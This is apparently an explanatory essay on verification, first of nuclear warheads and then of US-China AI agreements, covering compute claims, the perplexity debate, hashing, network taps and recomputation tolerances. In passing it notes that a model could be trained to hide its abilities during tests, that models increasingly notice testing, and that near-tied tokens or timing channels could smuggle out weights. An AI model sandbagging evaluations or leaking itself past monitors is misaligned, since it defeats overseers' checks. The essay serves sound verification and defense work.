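In April 2025, researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy proposed replacing the reference warhead with a neural network. *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector*, a South China Morning Post story reprinted in The Star, said the researchers had generated millions of virtual components and achieved "extremely high accuracy." The original paper, *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), gives no sample count or accuracy figure. The "world's first" claim is also doubtful, since *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* had already applied neural networks to the problem.

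The Chinese paper describes only computer simulations. Neutrons from a source split uranium-235 in the object, which releases faster neutrons. These pass through a plastic screen 10 centimeters thick with 400 holes, 60 percent of which the host fills with plastic rods in a secret pattern. Behind the screen, 1,024 bubble detectors record a scrambled image. Without the screen, the image clearly shows a round object.

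The researchers trained the network on simulated images labeled real or fake. One of the real warheads was a simplified public design with 12 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. The fakes included one whose uranium was only 49 percent uranium-235 and another with 4 kilograms of uranium removed. The network learned to recognize whether an object had enough uranium-235, at a high enough concentration, for a chain reaction.

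The network also accepted loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as a warhead. Lyu and colleagues count this as a success because it suggests that the network's output doesn't depend on the warhead's design. But it also means that a host could hand over loose uranium and keep its warheads, which is the main weakness of an attribute test.

Repeating the test may not help as much as Lyu and colleagues suggest. They compare it with a puzzle in which a bluffer has an even chance of passing each round, and so a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing all 16. But a neural network's errors may not be independent from round to round. If the network misclassifies a particular fake as real in one round, it may do so in all 16.

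Taking many images could also weaken the secrecy. The inspector receives the detector counts, and if the host changes the pattern of rods at random, the average of many images would approach what a uniform screen would show, and the object's outline might reappear. Lyu and colleagues show that single images no longer look like a sphere, but they don't analyze what many images would reveal together.

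### What the comparison still takes on trust

All of these methods except the Chinese proposal need a genuine reference warhead, as template methods do. In September 2014, specialists at Sandia examined the Princeton protocol in a tabletop exercise. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, observe that the items might all match because they are all empty containers. Even if the inspector takes the reference warhead from a missile on active duty, someone has to keep track of that warhead for as long as inspections continue, because every inspection requires it.

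Alignment has to be nearly perfect too. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a separate review by the Sandia group, warns that a slight misalignment would produce too many bubbles on one side of an edge inside the warhead and too few on the other. Even an error too small to see in one inspection could accumulate over many. If a detector reads 25 bubbles too high out of 5,000, the error is only about a third of a standard deviation. Over 100 inspections with the same misalignment, the average would be 3.5 standard deviations too high, and the inspector would have good evidence of an edge.

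The neutron dose needs just as much care. If the generator delivers 5 percent too few neutrons, a detector that should have gained 2,000 bubbles ends up 100 short, and one that should have gained 4,000 ends up 200 short. The shortfalls reveal where the warhead is thick and where it is thin. If the generator fails completely, the inspector sees the entire preload. An accident could therefore expose an honest host's secrets, which is much worse than a false alarm from a green-light machine.

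Marleau and colleagues suggest shuffling the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so that the inspector can see that something is wrong but not where. Glaser and Goldston propose that the parties photograph the detectors without developing the film. The host then inspects the detectors in private before releasing them, and the inspector can use the film to confirm that nobody has altered them. But the private inspection would let the host withhold bad results and blame misalignment. A host that did this after every failure and tried again would have a 7 in 8 chance of getting a fake accepted within three tries. The parties would need to limit retries or count a withheld result as a failure.

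The detectors themselves must be genuine. A host could fill a detector with 5,000 bubbles and make it insensitive to neutrons, so that it gave the right reading for any object. Philippe and colleagues therefore let the inspector pick some detectors after the measurement, squeeze the bubbles back into droplets under pressure, and expose the detectors again to see whether they still work. Genuine detectors also vary in sensitivity. Those at Princeton differed by 3.7 percent, which would shift a reading of 5,000 bubbles by 2.6 standard deviations if uncorrected.

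### No trial between rivals yet

No rival governments have tried any of these methods together. American teams tested the Princeton, MIT and Sandia systems on harmless objects in the United States, and the Chinese method has only been simulated on computers. Danagoulian told MIT News in 2016 that he hoped Russian scientists would study his group's ideas and agree to work on them jointly.

The closest that rival states have come to a joint experiment with these methods is a joint proposal. According to The Star, the Chinese project builds on a protocol that Chinese and American scientists proposed together more than a decade earlier. Its developers still have to persuade Chinese military leaders that the system would not leak secrets, and persuade other countries, particularly the United States, to use it.

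A first joint trial of the Princeton method could use metal cubes instead of a warhead. One side could hide the cubes under a cover and prepare the preloads, sometimes with a fake, while the other, acting as inspector, chose the pairings and examined the detectors. Both sides could then compare how often the inspectors caught the fakes with the mathematically predicted rate, and try to reconstruct the hidden pattern from the inspectors' data.

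## Choosing claims about AI that a test can settle

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over instruments but agreed that they should measure yield. Governments that wanted to run a similar experiment on AI would first have to decide what to measure, because nobody has settled which quantity should take the place of yield. "Neither country will build AI it can't control" is a goal, and no instrument could show it to be false. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how to turn such goals into "concrete, checkable claims" before discussing ways to check them.

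A good claim should be exact and measurable, and it should rule out something dangerous. The hardest requirement to meet is that a host shouldn't be able to satisfy the wording easily while defeating the claim's purpose.

### Five candidates

Most proposals concern either AI models or compute, the chips and processing that developers use to train and run those models. A workload is a job that runs on the chips.

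| Claim | Exactness | Measurability | Relevance to danger | How a host could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| These chips are in this building | High, with serial numbers and an address | Good | Low, since the same chips do harmless and dangerous work | Keep other chips off the list |
| This cluster ran no training run above a set size | Good, once the parties define a run | Fair, if inspectors can account for the chips' work | High at first, then lower as methods improve | Split the run into pieces or do it elsewhere |
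| This cluster ran only declared workloads | Good, if the declarations are detailed | Fair, for the same reason | Depends on what the host may declare | Describe a dangerous job as a harmless one |
| The model in use is the one that took this evaluation | High | Good, with digital fingerprints | Depends on the evaluation | Train the model to hide its abilities during the test |
| No model exceeds a set level of capability | Low until the parties agree on a measure | Poor | Highest | Submit a weakened copy |

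Locating AI chips is the closest equivalent to counting missiles. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, rely on it in a draft agreement. Under that agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the number of operations in a training run. But Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that finding a data center is far from knowing what it does.

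A recent case shows why rivals might want to check that a cluster did no large training run. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that this hurt its competitive position. They complain that OpenAI makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. The other labs can't check that OpenAI paused, either.

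The claim about declared workloads is broader, but its usefulness depends on what the declarations say, since a host that truthfully declares a dangerous job has complied. Small differences in wording also affect whether a claim can be checked. Baker and colleagues think methods built for large-scale computing could check a rule on 90 percent of a model's training data, but not necessarily a rule on all of it, because a small, easily hidden job could break the stricter rule.

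Linking an evaluation to a model would strengthen rules that already exist. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the European Union, the United States and China require developers to report on their own systems, but adds that such reports don't replace outside checks. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a post by a team that builds verification tools, lists two claims of this kind: that the model on a given set of chips is a specific model that has passed certain evaluations, and that training follows agreed code and data. Some tools can check several rules and others only one, so Amodo wants companies and governments to say which claims matter most before engineers build the wrong tools.

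Capability is what people worry about, and it is the hardest of the five to measure. METR, a research group in Berkeley, estimates how long a programming task a model can complete, judged by the time a human programmer would need. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an estimate of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. On the logarithmic scale used for yields, that is an uncertainty factor of about 3.6, and the Reagan administration had thought a factor of two too crude for yields. Under a 20-hour limit, an inspector could not have said whether the model was legal. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could establish an upper bound.

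Measures of AI's role in AI research have a different problem, because the result depends on how that role is defined. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude leads 26 percent of the company's AI research and development and takes part in more than 90 percent. The company would be far below a 50 percent limit on work that AI leads, but far above the same limit on work that AI takes part in. Giving assessors access doesn't remove the difficulty. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the assessors see a great deal and then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

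Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes a recommendation to California's legislature that would let the state cap the compute a company uses to have AI systems do AI research. This avoids having to measure acceleration, which is harder than counting compute, though inspectors would still have to decide which jobs are research.

### The perplexity exchange

The most prominent attempt to put a number on capability is OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on November 22, 2026. Developers first pretrain a language model by having it predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across an enormous collection of text. Perplexity measures how well the model then predicts text it has not seen. Researchers usually quote its logarithm, also called the pretraining loss:

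$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37 percent, and GPT-4's loss of 0.91 means it typically gave 40 percent.

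Pachocki argues that this number has tracked progress for years while particular tests stopped being useful, and that surprising abilities keep appearing as it falls. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year. When it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, groundbreaking results started to follow one after another. He expects more transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He therefore wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone.

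Altman and Brockman took this up eight days later. They proposed setting evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted to use it alongside other evaluations.

OpenAI did not make an exact claim such as "This model's loss on the agreed text is no lower than 0.70." PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that he did not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it.

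Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as the basis for a limit. The most important is that it misses reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the exchange, gives his comparison of four OpenAI models, using a capability index that Anthropic maintains:

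| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 scores 12 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. METR's estimates are consistent with this. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. According to Lee's figures, the length of the tasks a model could complete rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours over the same period.

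A loss of 0.90 can correspond to a capability score of 127 or 149, just as the same seismic magnitude corresponded to different explosive yields in Kazakhstan and Nevada. The seismic correction depended on rock that didn't change during the dispute, but the correction from loss to capability depends on how much reinforcement learning the developer chooses to do, so the inspected party controls it.

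Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can change the measured loss. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, changing the training setup or the test format would be enough. Tokenization is a simple example. If a model's total loss on a passage is 170 units and the developer's software splits the passage into 250 tokens, the loss is 0.68 per token, inside the range where Pachocki expects new abilities. If the software splits the same passage into 200 longer tokens, the loss is 0.85 per token and the model looks harmless, although its predictions are no worse. The parties could fix this by measuring loss per character. They would find it harder to stop a host from handing over a weaker copy, because almost anyone can make a model perform badly, whereas disguising a large nuclear test would have been slow and expensive.

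Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automated scores for misaligned behavior fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 as its pretrained models grew. Kaplan cautions that this trend is hard to interpret because models are getting better at noticing when they are being tested.

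His objections are convincing against a limit based on loss alone. OpenAI had not quite proposed one, and Pachocki himself had said that among the measure's weaknesses were that it is hard to compare across labs and does not capture the effects of later training. The remaining dispute is over how much loss should count relative to other measures. Kaplan would add capability benchmarks, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI speeds up research, resident outside auditors, and a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor. These cover more of the danger, but only the delay is easy to state as a claim that could be shown to be false.

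The two companies each measured loss on their own code, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable, as oaoage notes. They could copy the 1988 exchange of data on past nuclear tests by each scoring five retired models on the same text, which neither company has seen before. This would put their losses on one scale and show how widely capability varies at the same loss.

### Differences from a warhead

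A claim that a host no longer has a certain model is nearly impossible to test. Destroying a warhead leaves one fewer in the world, but a model is a file, and an inspector who watches a host delete it learns only that one copy is gone. Identity is easier to check for models than for warheads. Warhead inspectors have never found a good way to show that the first object a host presents is genuine, whereas a digital fingerprint taken from a file will match an exact copy and practically nothing else. However, a matching fingerprint doesn't show that the host's best model is among the files inspected.

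The chips reveal even less. Plutonium-239 emits the same gamma rays every day, whatever its owner intends. But a chip can train a dangerous model one day and answer homework questions the next, and the change leaves no trace that an inspector could measure. The inspector has to establish what the chips did over a period of time, so the claim must specify when that period starts and ends.

Many of the important claims are also negative. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack and colleagues, lists the unequal burden of proof for such claims among the main challenges. A host can prove that it ran an evaluation by producing the record, but to prove that it did not train a model, it has to account for nearly everything its chips did. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests also involved a negative claim, that no larger test had taken place, but seismometers around the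 world can detect a large explosion. High power use is a less reliable sign of a large training run, because answering millions of users also takes a lot of power.

Finally, the methods change quickly, which is awkward for any limit on compute. The number of operations in a training run is roughly

$$\text{operations} = \text{chips} \times \text{speed} \times \text{share of full speed} \times \text{time}$$

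In round numbers, 30,000 chips that can each do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and average 40 percent of that, would take a little over three months to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A cap at that level would still have missed most of the models a leading company released in 2026. Kaplan disclosed, as IT之家 reports, that most of Anthropic's Claude models from that year took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and many took far fewer.

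Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months, rather than as a fixed number of operations. Five thousand of the chips in the example would do about 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 90 days, so this definition might catch some of the models that a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> missed. The threshold also rises as chips get faster, but it does not adjust for better training methods. If each year's methods needed only a third as much compute for the same ability (an invented rate), a cap of 10<sup>25</sup> would after two years permit abilities that had once taken 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. An AI limit would therefore need an expiry date, unlike the 1974 treaty's limit of 150 kilotons, which stayed meaningful for decades without being changed.

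### Maps of the problem

Researchers have tried to lay out the whole task from different starting points. Scher and colleagues begin with the treaty they want, a halt to the premature development of superintelligence, and ask what the parties would have to check. Baker and colleagues leave the rule open, because they think most of the work is the same for any rule. Inspectors would need to establish four things:

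- the host produced its declared models and their outputs in the way it says
- those models, data and code have the properties the rule requires
- the host's known data centers did nothing else of significant size
- the host has no hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips

They then describe six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle cover all four. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

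A host that wants to cheat will do so where inspectors are least likely to notice. If inspectors would detect a violation 90 percent of the time at three sites but only 30 percent of the time at a hidden data center, their effective detection rate is 30 percent. Baker and colleagues add that a host might also combine small violations in several places. A joint experiment can work on known data centers, but it is of little use for finding hidden ones, just as the 1989 chemical weapons exchange was of little use for finding the Novichok program.

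Shih and colleagues divide the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. These rely roughly on people, on computations others can check, and on hardware, respectively, so the division overlaps with the six layers. Shih and colleagues call the three approaches complementary, and Baker and colleagues likewise want several layers to back each other up.

According to the maps, states will accept limits more readily if they can check on each other, and a central difficulty is checking without exposing secrets. The more detailed maps add that this may prove workable once engineers have built and tested equipment that is still immature. Chinese and Western researchers reached this conclusion together, which is encouraging, although a shared paper commits neither government to anything. The maps are less useful for choosing a rule. Baker and colleagues say that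 inspectors could confirm that a model took fewer than a given number of operations, or scored below a given level on a test, without anyone knowing whether the limit made the world safer.

### One claim in full

For a first experiment, the absence of a large training run is probably the best thing to test. It is close to what a treaty might limit, and it forces both sides to deal with a negative claim. It also avoids the argument over how to measure capability. The cluster can be small, since the purpose is to find out whether the check works. The numbers here are illustrative:

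> The host claims that from 00:00 UTC on March 1 to 00:00 UTC on March 31, 2027, it carried out no training run of more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations on the covered equipment. The **covered equipment** is the 1,024 AI chips whose serial numbers appear in the annex, all in one hall of the named data center, and any spare chip that replaces one of them. A **training run** is all computation that changes a model's weights (the numbers it learns), plus all computation that generates material for it to learn from, including its attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning. Runs during the period count as one run if any of them starts from weights that another produced or learns from another's outputs. **Operations** are all additions and multiplications of numbers that the chips perform for the run, at any precision, including work the host later discards or repeats. The claim excludes hardware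 tests that total no more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations over the period, and any computation that the inspector requests.

The definition of a run includes reinforcement learning, which addresses Kaplan's main objection. It also prevents the host from splitting one large job into smaller ones. The exception for hardware tests is limited because the host could otherwise label anything a test.

At 40 percent of full speed, the cluster would do about 1.06 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in the 30 days. A run at the threshold would use a little less than a tenth of that, which is nearly three days of the whole cluster's work. If inspectors could account for the cluster's work to within 5 percent, at most about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations would be unexplained, which is half the threshold and too few for a forbidden run. With an error of 20 percent, inspectors could miss a run of twice the permitted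 size. The two sides would therefore have to measure the error before signing the claim with this threshold.

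## Checking AI computation without seeing models or data

To test the claim at the end of the last section, an inspector has to find out what 1,024 chips did for a month. The host's records would show this, but they contain its models, research and users' conversations, so it won't hand them over. Most proposals therefore leave the records with the host. The inspector picks a small random sample, and equipment on the host's premises checks it and reveals only whether the records were true.

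### Commitments

The inspector first needs to stop the host from rewriting its records after learning which ones will be checked. A commitment does this by fixing the data in advance without revealing it. The host puts a record through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short number. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces a 256-bit number. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the number or to find a second file that matches it.

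Predictable records need an extra step. If a record can only be the word "training" or the word "answering," the inspector could hash both words and see which one fits. The host therefore attaches a long random number *r* to the record *m* before hashing them together:

$$c = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

The inspector receives only *c*. Months later the host can open the commitment by revealing *r* and *m*, and anyone can check that they give the same *c*.

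But a host can just as easily commit to a false record, so the fingerprints need to come from something the host can't make up, such as the traffic on the cables that connect its chips to the outside world.

### One workload from start to finish

Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a system built around those cables. It assumes that the host government is colluding with all its companies to cheat, and that the inspector's government wants to steal the host's models. Neither side has to trust the other's chips.

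Suppose that on March 9 a user sends a question to the cluster and a declared model answers it. The check would go roughly like this:

1. The question and the answer pass through a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable. The tap hashes the data in small groups, without working out what any of it means.

2. Only the hashes leave the building. They travel down an optical fiber that splits in two, so the host receives exactly what the inspector receives. The host hashes its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else. The tap doesn't even send the time, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry a hidden message.

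3. The host keeps the traffic itself and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which job.

4. Weeks later, the inspector chooses some hashes at random, including the ones for this answer.

5. The host feeds the matching traffic into a sealed computing room in its own data center, along with the model and the settings it used. Computers in the room hash the traffic and compare the results with the commitments.

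6. The computers run the job again and check whether the model gives the answer that the tap recorded.

7. If the computers agree with each other, a short verdict leaves the room, again on a split fiber.

If the host can't produce the traffic, or the traffic's hash is wrong, the host has failed. If the traffic is genuine but the recomputed answer differs, the parties have to investigate, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. If the computers' results differ from one another, there is no verdict, and the parties investigate that too.

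The sealed room avoids the need for both sides to trust the same computer. It holds at least three sets of computers from different supply chains, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party. All receive the same inputs, and nothing leaves the room unless their outputs match. Both sides need to trust only simple parts such as fiber splitters, which can be two strands of glass fused together, and either side can examine these under a microscope.

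Each side also needs fast chips to run the model, and fast chips are too complicated to vet. Cankaya proposes having a small, trusted computer give the job to an untrusted fast one without revealing the answer the host claimed, so that a sabotaged chip can't simply repeat that answer.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the tap design at greater length. In it, processors that are not mutually trusted double-check the hashes. According to Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, the tap must also erase anything in the traffic that nobody could check afterward, such as tiny variations in timing, because the host could use these to communicate secretly with its own chips.

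### How many pieces to check

The inspector can't rerun everything, but sampling is surprisingly effective. If a fraction *f* of the declared pieces is false, one random check misses with probability 1 − *f*, and *k* checks all miss with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of finding at least one false piece is therefore

$$P = 1-(1-f)^k$$

| Share of pieces that are false | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
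|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 63% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1 percent | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01 percent | 1% | 3% | 26% |

Reaching 95 percent confidence takes about 3/*f* checks regardless of the total number of pieces, so 300 checks are as informative about a billion pieces as about a million.

Large data centers are harder to check than small ones because a violation of a given size is a smaller fraction of their work. In the sample claim, a forbidden run of 10<sup>23</sup> operations would be about 9.4 percent of the cluster's work for the month. If the host passed it off as ordinary work, 31 checks would probably expose it. In a data center with 200,000 similar chips, the same run would be about 0.05 percent of the month's work, and the inspector would need about 6,200 checks.

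The formula also depends on several assumptions:

- The host commits before the inspector draws the sample, and can't predict the draw.
- The pieces represent equal amounts of computing. Otherwise the host could put the whole forbidden job into one enormous piece and hope that nobody picks it.
- The records cover everything the chips did.
- Every false piece fails recomputation.
- Every true piece passes.

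If a false piece fails a check with probability *q*, the *f* in the formula becomes *fq*. If a host falsifies 1 percent of its pieces so well that only one in ten of the false pieces fails, the inspector needs 3,000 checks instead of 300.

The last assumption matters just as much to the host. If 1 percent of an honest host's pieces fail for technical reasons, the host has a 95 percent chance of at least one failure in 300 checks. With current AI software, the failure rate can be far higher than 1 percent.

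### Why honest recomputation disagrees

Computers round off numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, then adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

An AI chip does billions of such additions, many at the same time. Their order depends partly on how many requests the software is processing together, which changes from moment to moment in a busy data center. The order also differs between chips and software versions. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one large model was asked the same question 1,000 times, with the usual random choice of words switched off, and gave 80 different answers.

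The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which token a language model produces when two are nearly tied. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a score. The software usually adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total, so the same question can get different answers. If the host records the seed that generated the random numbers, the inspector can reproduce them, leaving only the rounding differences.

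The recomputation feeds the host's answer into the model and works out, at each position, which token the model should have chosen next based on the host's preceding tokens. This keeps one early difference from changing the rest of the comparison. It is also faster than generating the answer from scratch, because the chips can process all the positions at once.

With this method, Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, replayed honest answers from four models and found that only 0.4 to 1.75 percent of the tokens differed, but 41 to 87 percent of the answers contained at least one difference. An inspector who required every token in an answer to match would accuse an honest host in the first few checks.

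### Setting a tolerance

Honest mismatches occur mostly where two tokens were nearly tied, and inspectors can use this pattern. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found that the closest choices came out differently 10 to 40 percent of the time, compared with less than 0.1 percent for choices with a wide gap.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore measure how far the host's token falls below the best token. If the recomputation gives the best token a total of 5.02 and the host's token 5.01, the gap of 0.01 is probably due to rounding. If the host's token scores 2.00, rounding probably doesn't explain the gap. They average the gaps over many tokens and compare the result with averages from trusted machines. They set the threshold just above the usual range for trusted machines, for example at a level that only 1 percent of those machines' batches would exceed.

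Researchers tested the method on three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, generating about a million tokens in each of nine setups. In one important case, the host secretly runs a lower-precision copy of the declared model, storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16, which would free some of its chips for undeclared work. The method distinguished this copy from the real model almost perfectly within 300 tokens, which is less than a page of text. Compression of only the model's working memory was harder to detect, requiring roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

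The tolerance has to cover every setup that the parties consider honest, and a wider tolerance makes cheating harder to detect. When the researchers pooled results from two types of chip for the 30-billion-parameter model, they could no longer detect a small change in how randomly the model chose its words. They could detect it when the inspector used the same equipment as the host. One popular software package produced differences about as large as those from the memory-saving trick, so the researchers excluded the package from the setups they counted as honest. In a treaty, the parties would have to negotiate that exclusion, since the host might really be using the package.

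Whatever the threshold, a host that stays just below it can still hide information in its choices between near-tied tokens. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) estimate that for one model this leaves the host less than 0.5 percent of the output's capacity, which would slow the smuggling of a large file more than 200-fold. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* builds a checking system on this idea. The inspector limits how much of the output the declared computation can leave unexplained, rather than requiring an exact match.

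False alarms also add up over many checks, as they did for nuclear tests. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues avoid this by accumulating evidence across answers, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 percent however long the monitoring lasts. This works only while the host's prompts, model and software stay similar to those used to set the threshold, and a data center may update its software every week.

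### Getting an exact match

Rounding differences look random, but most of them have a definite cause. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reports that ordinary software on Nvidia chips gave identical results, down to the last bit, whenever the conditions were the same. The host would need to record five things:

- the type of chip
- the exact model
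- how the work was divided among the chips
- the software versions
- how many requests the chips processed together at each step

Only the last changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per step.

The inspector doesn't need the same chips, either. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips. In tests on a small, 4-billion-parameter model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values compared in the attention blocks, the most complicated part of the calculation.

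Requiring an exact match prevents a cheating host from passing off discrepancies as rounding differences, and it makes the rounding itself useful as evidence. If the host mixes undeclared requests with the declared ones, the chips may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding so that the declared answers no longer match. This check can miss undeclared requests, because neighboring batch sizes sometimes gave the same result with long texts.

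Karvonen and colleagues write that exact reproduction is rarely achievable in practice, which seems to contradict this, but the two papers assume different hosts. A customer checking a commercial service has to accept whatever equipment the company uses. Under an agreement between governments, the host could be required to record the five conditions and avoid software that breaks the method. Some software breaks it by adding numbers in whatever order they arrive, and one of the models that Cankaya tested gave different results on repeated runs for this reason.

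The host could also switch to whole numbers, which avoid the problem because adding them in any order gives the same total. Baker and colleagues call this the simplest solution. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical results on an ordinary processor and a graphics chip. But it measures speed only against slower versions of its own software, so it is unclear how much speed a commercial host would lose by switching.

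Training is harder to recompute than answering because it uses more of the software that adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya's tests covered only answering, but *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) recomputed pieces of training and found small errors that grew with the length of the piece. Inspectors can keep the pieces short, but the host then has to stop and record its progress more often. This difficulty matters less for the sample claim, because the host says that its chips were mostly doing work other than training, and the inspector can check that work instead.

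### Work that never reaches the cable

A forbidden training run inside the cluster might send almost no data past the tap. Every declared answer could be genuine and every check succeed while some of the chips ran undeclared work.

The inspector therefore also has to compare the declared work with what the chips could have done. A run at the limit in the sample claim needs less than 4 percent of the cluster's full speed, so a host that declared 40 percent but ran at 44 percent could fit the whole run into the difference. Cankaya proposes simulating how busy the declared jobs would have kept the chips and their memory, and comparing the result with how much the cluster produced. The method would need to be accurate to a few percentage points, and Cankaya reports no measurements of that kind.

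The tap provides a second defense, because a secretly trained model is of little use if it can't leave the data center. Moving a terabyte of unexplained data past the tap would be conspicuous. The host could try another route, such as radio signals or the power lines. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes enclosures, sensors, jamming and surprise inspections. The parts would cost less than 1 percent of what the cluster costs. The design would tolerate leaks of several thousand bits per second.

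At 5,000 bits per second, sending a one-terabyte model would take about 50 years, but the same channel could carry 54 megabytes a day, or around nine million words of plain text. Limiting the channel to this rate would keep a stolen or secret model inside the building, but it would not stop the host from querying the model and reading its output.

### The alternatives

Engineers have other ways to check a computation, and each one asks the parties to trust something different.

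| Method | What the parties must trust | Cost | What could leak | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation in a sealed room | Their own computers, and simple shared parts | Small, since only a sample is rerun | The whole model, if the room fails | Many parts exist, but the full design is a draft |
| Secure enclaves and chip attestation | The chip's maker and its government | Low | Anything in the enclave, if someone breaks it | On sale, but poorly suited to rivals |
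| Zero-knowledge proofs | The mathematics and the software | High for each check | Usually the model's general structure | Demonstrated on models of moderate size |
| Power and other physical sensors | The sensors and their placement | Low | The rhythm of the host's work | Parts exist, but cheats may fool them |
| Memory wipes | Timing devices, and figures for total memory | Minutes to hours of lost work | Very little | Early experiments |
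| Human inspectors | Escorts, guards and the inspectors themselves | Staff and disruption | Whatever visitors see | Available now |

A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip that keeps data hidden even from the chip's owner. In a process called attestation, the chip uses a key built in at the factory to sign a statement of which program it is running. This method is the most convenient but the least suitable for the United States and China, because both would have to believe that no intelligence service had compromised the manufacturer. Cankaya points out that researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which adds no circuits and is nearly invisible even under an electron microscope.

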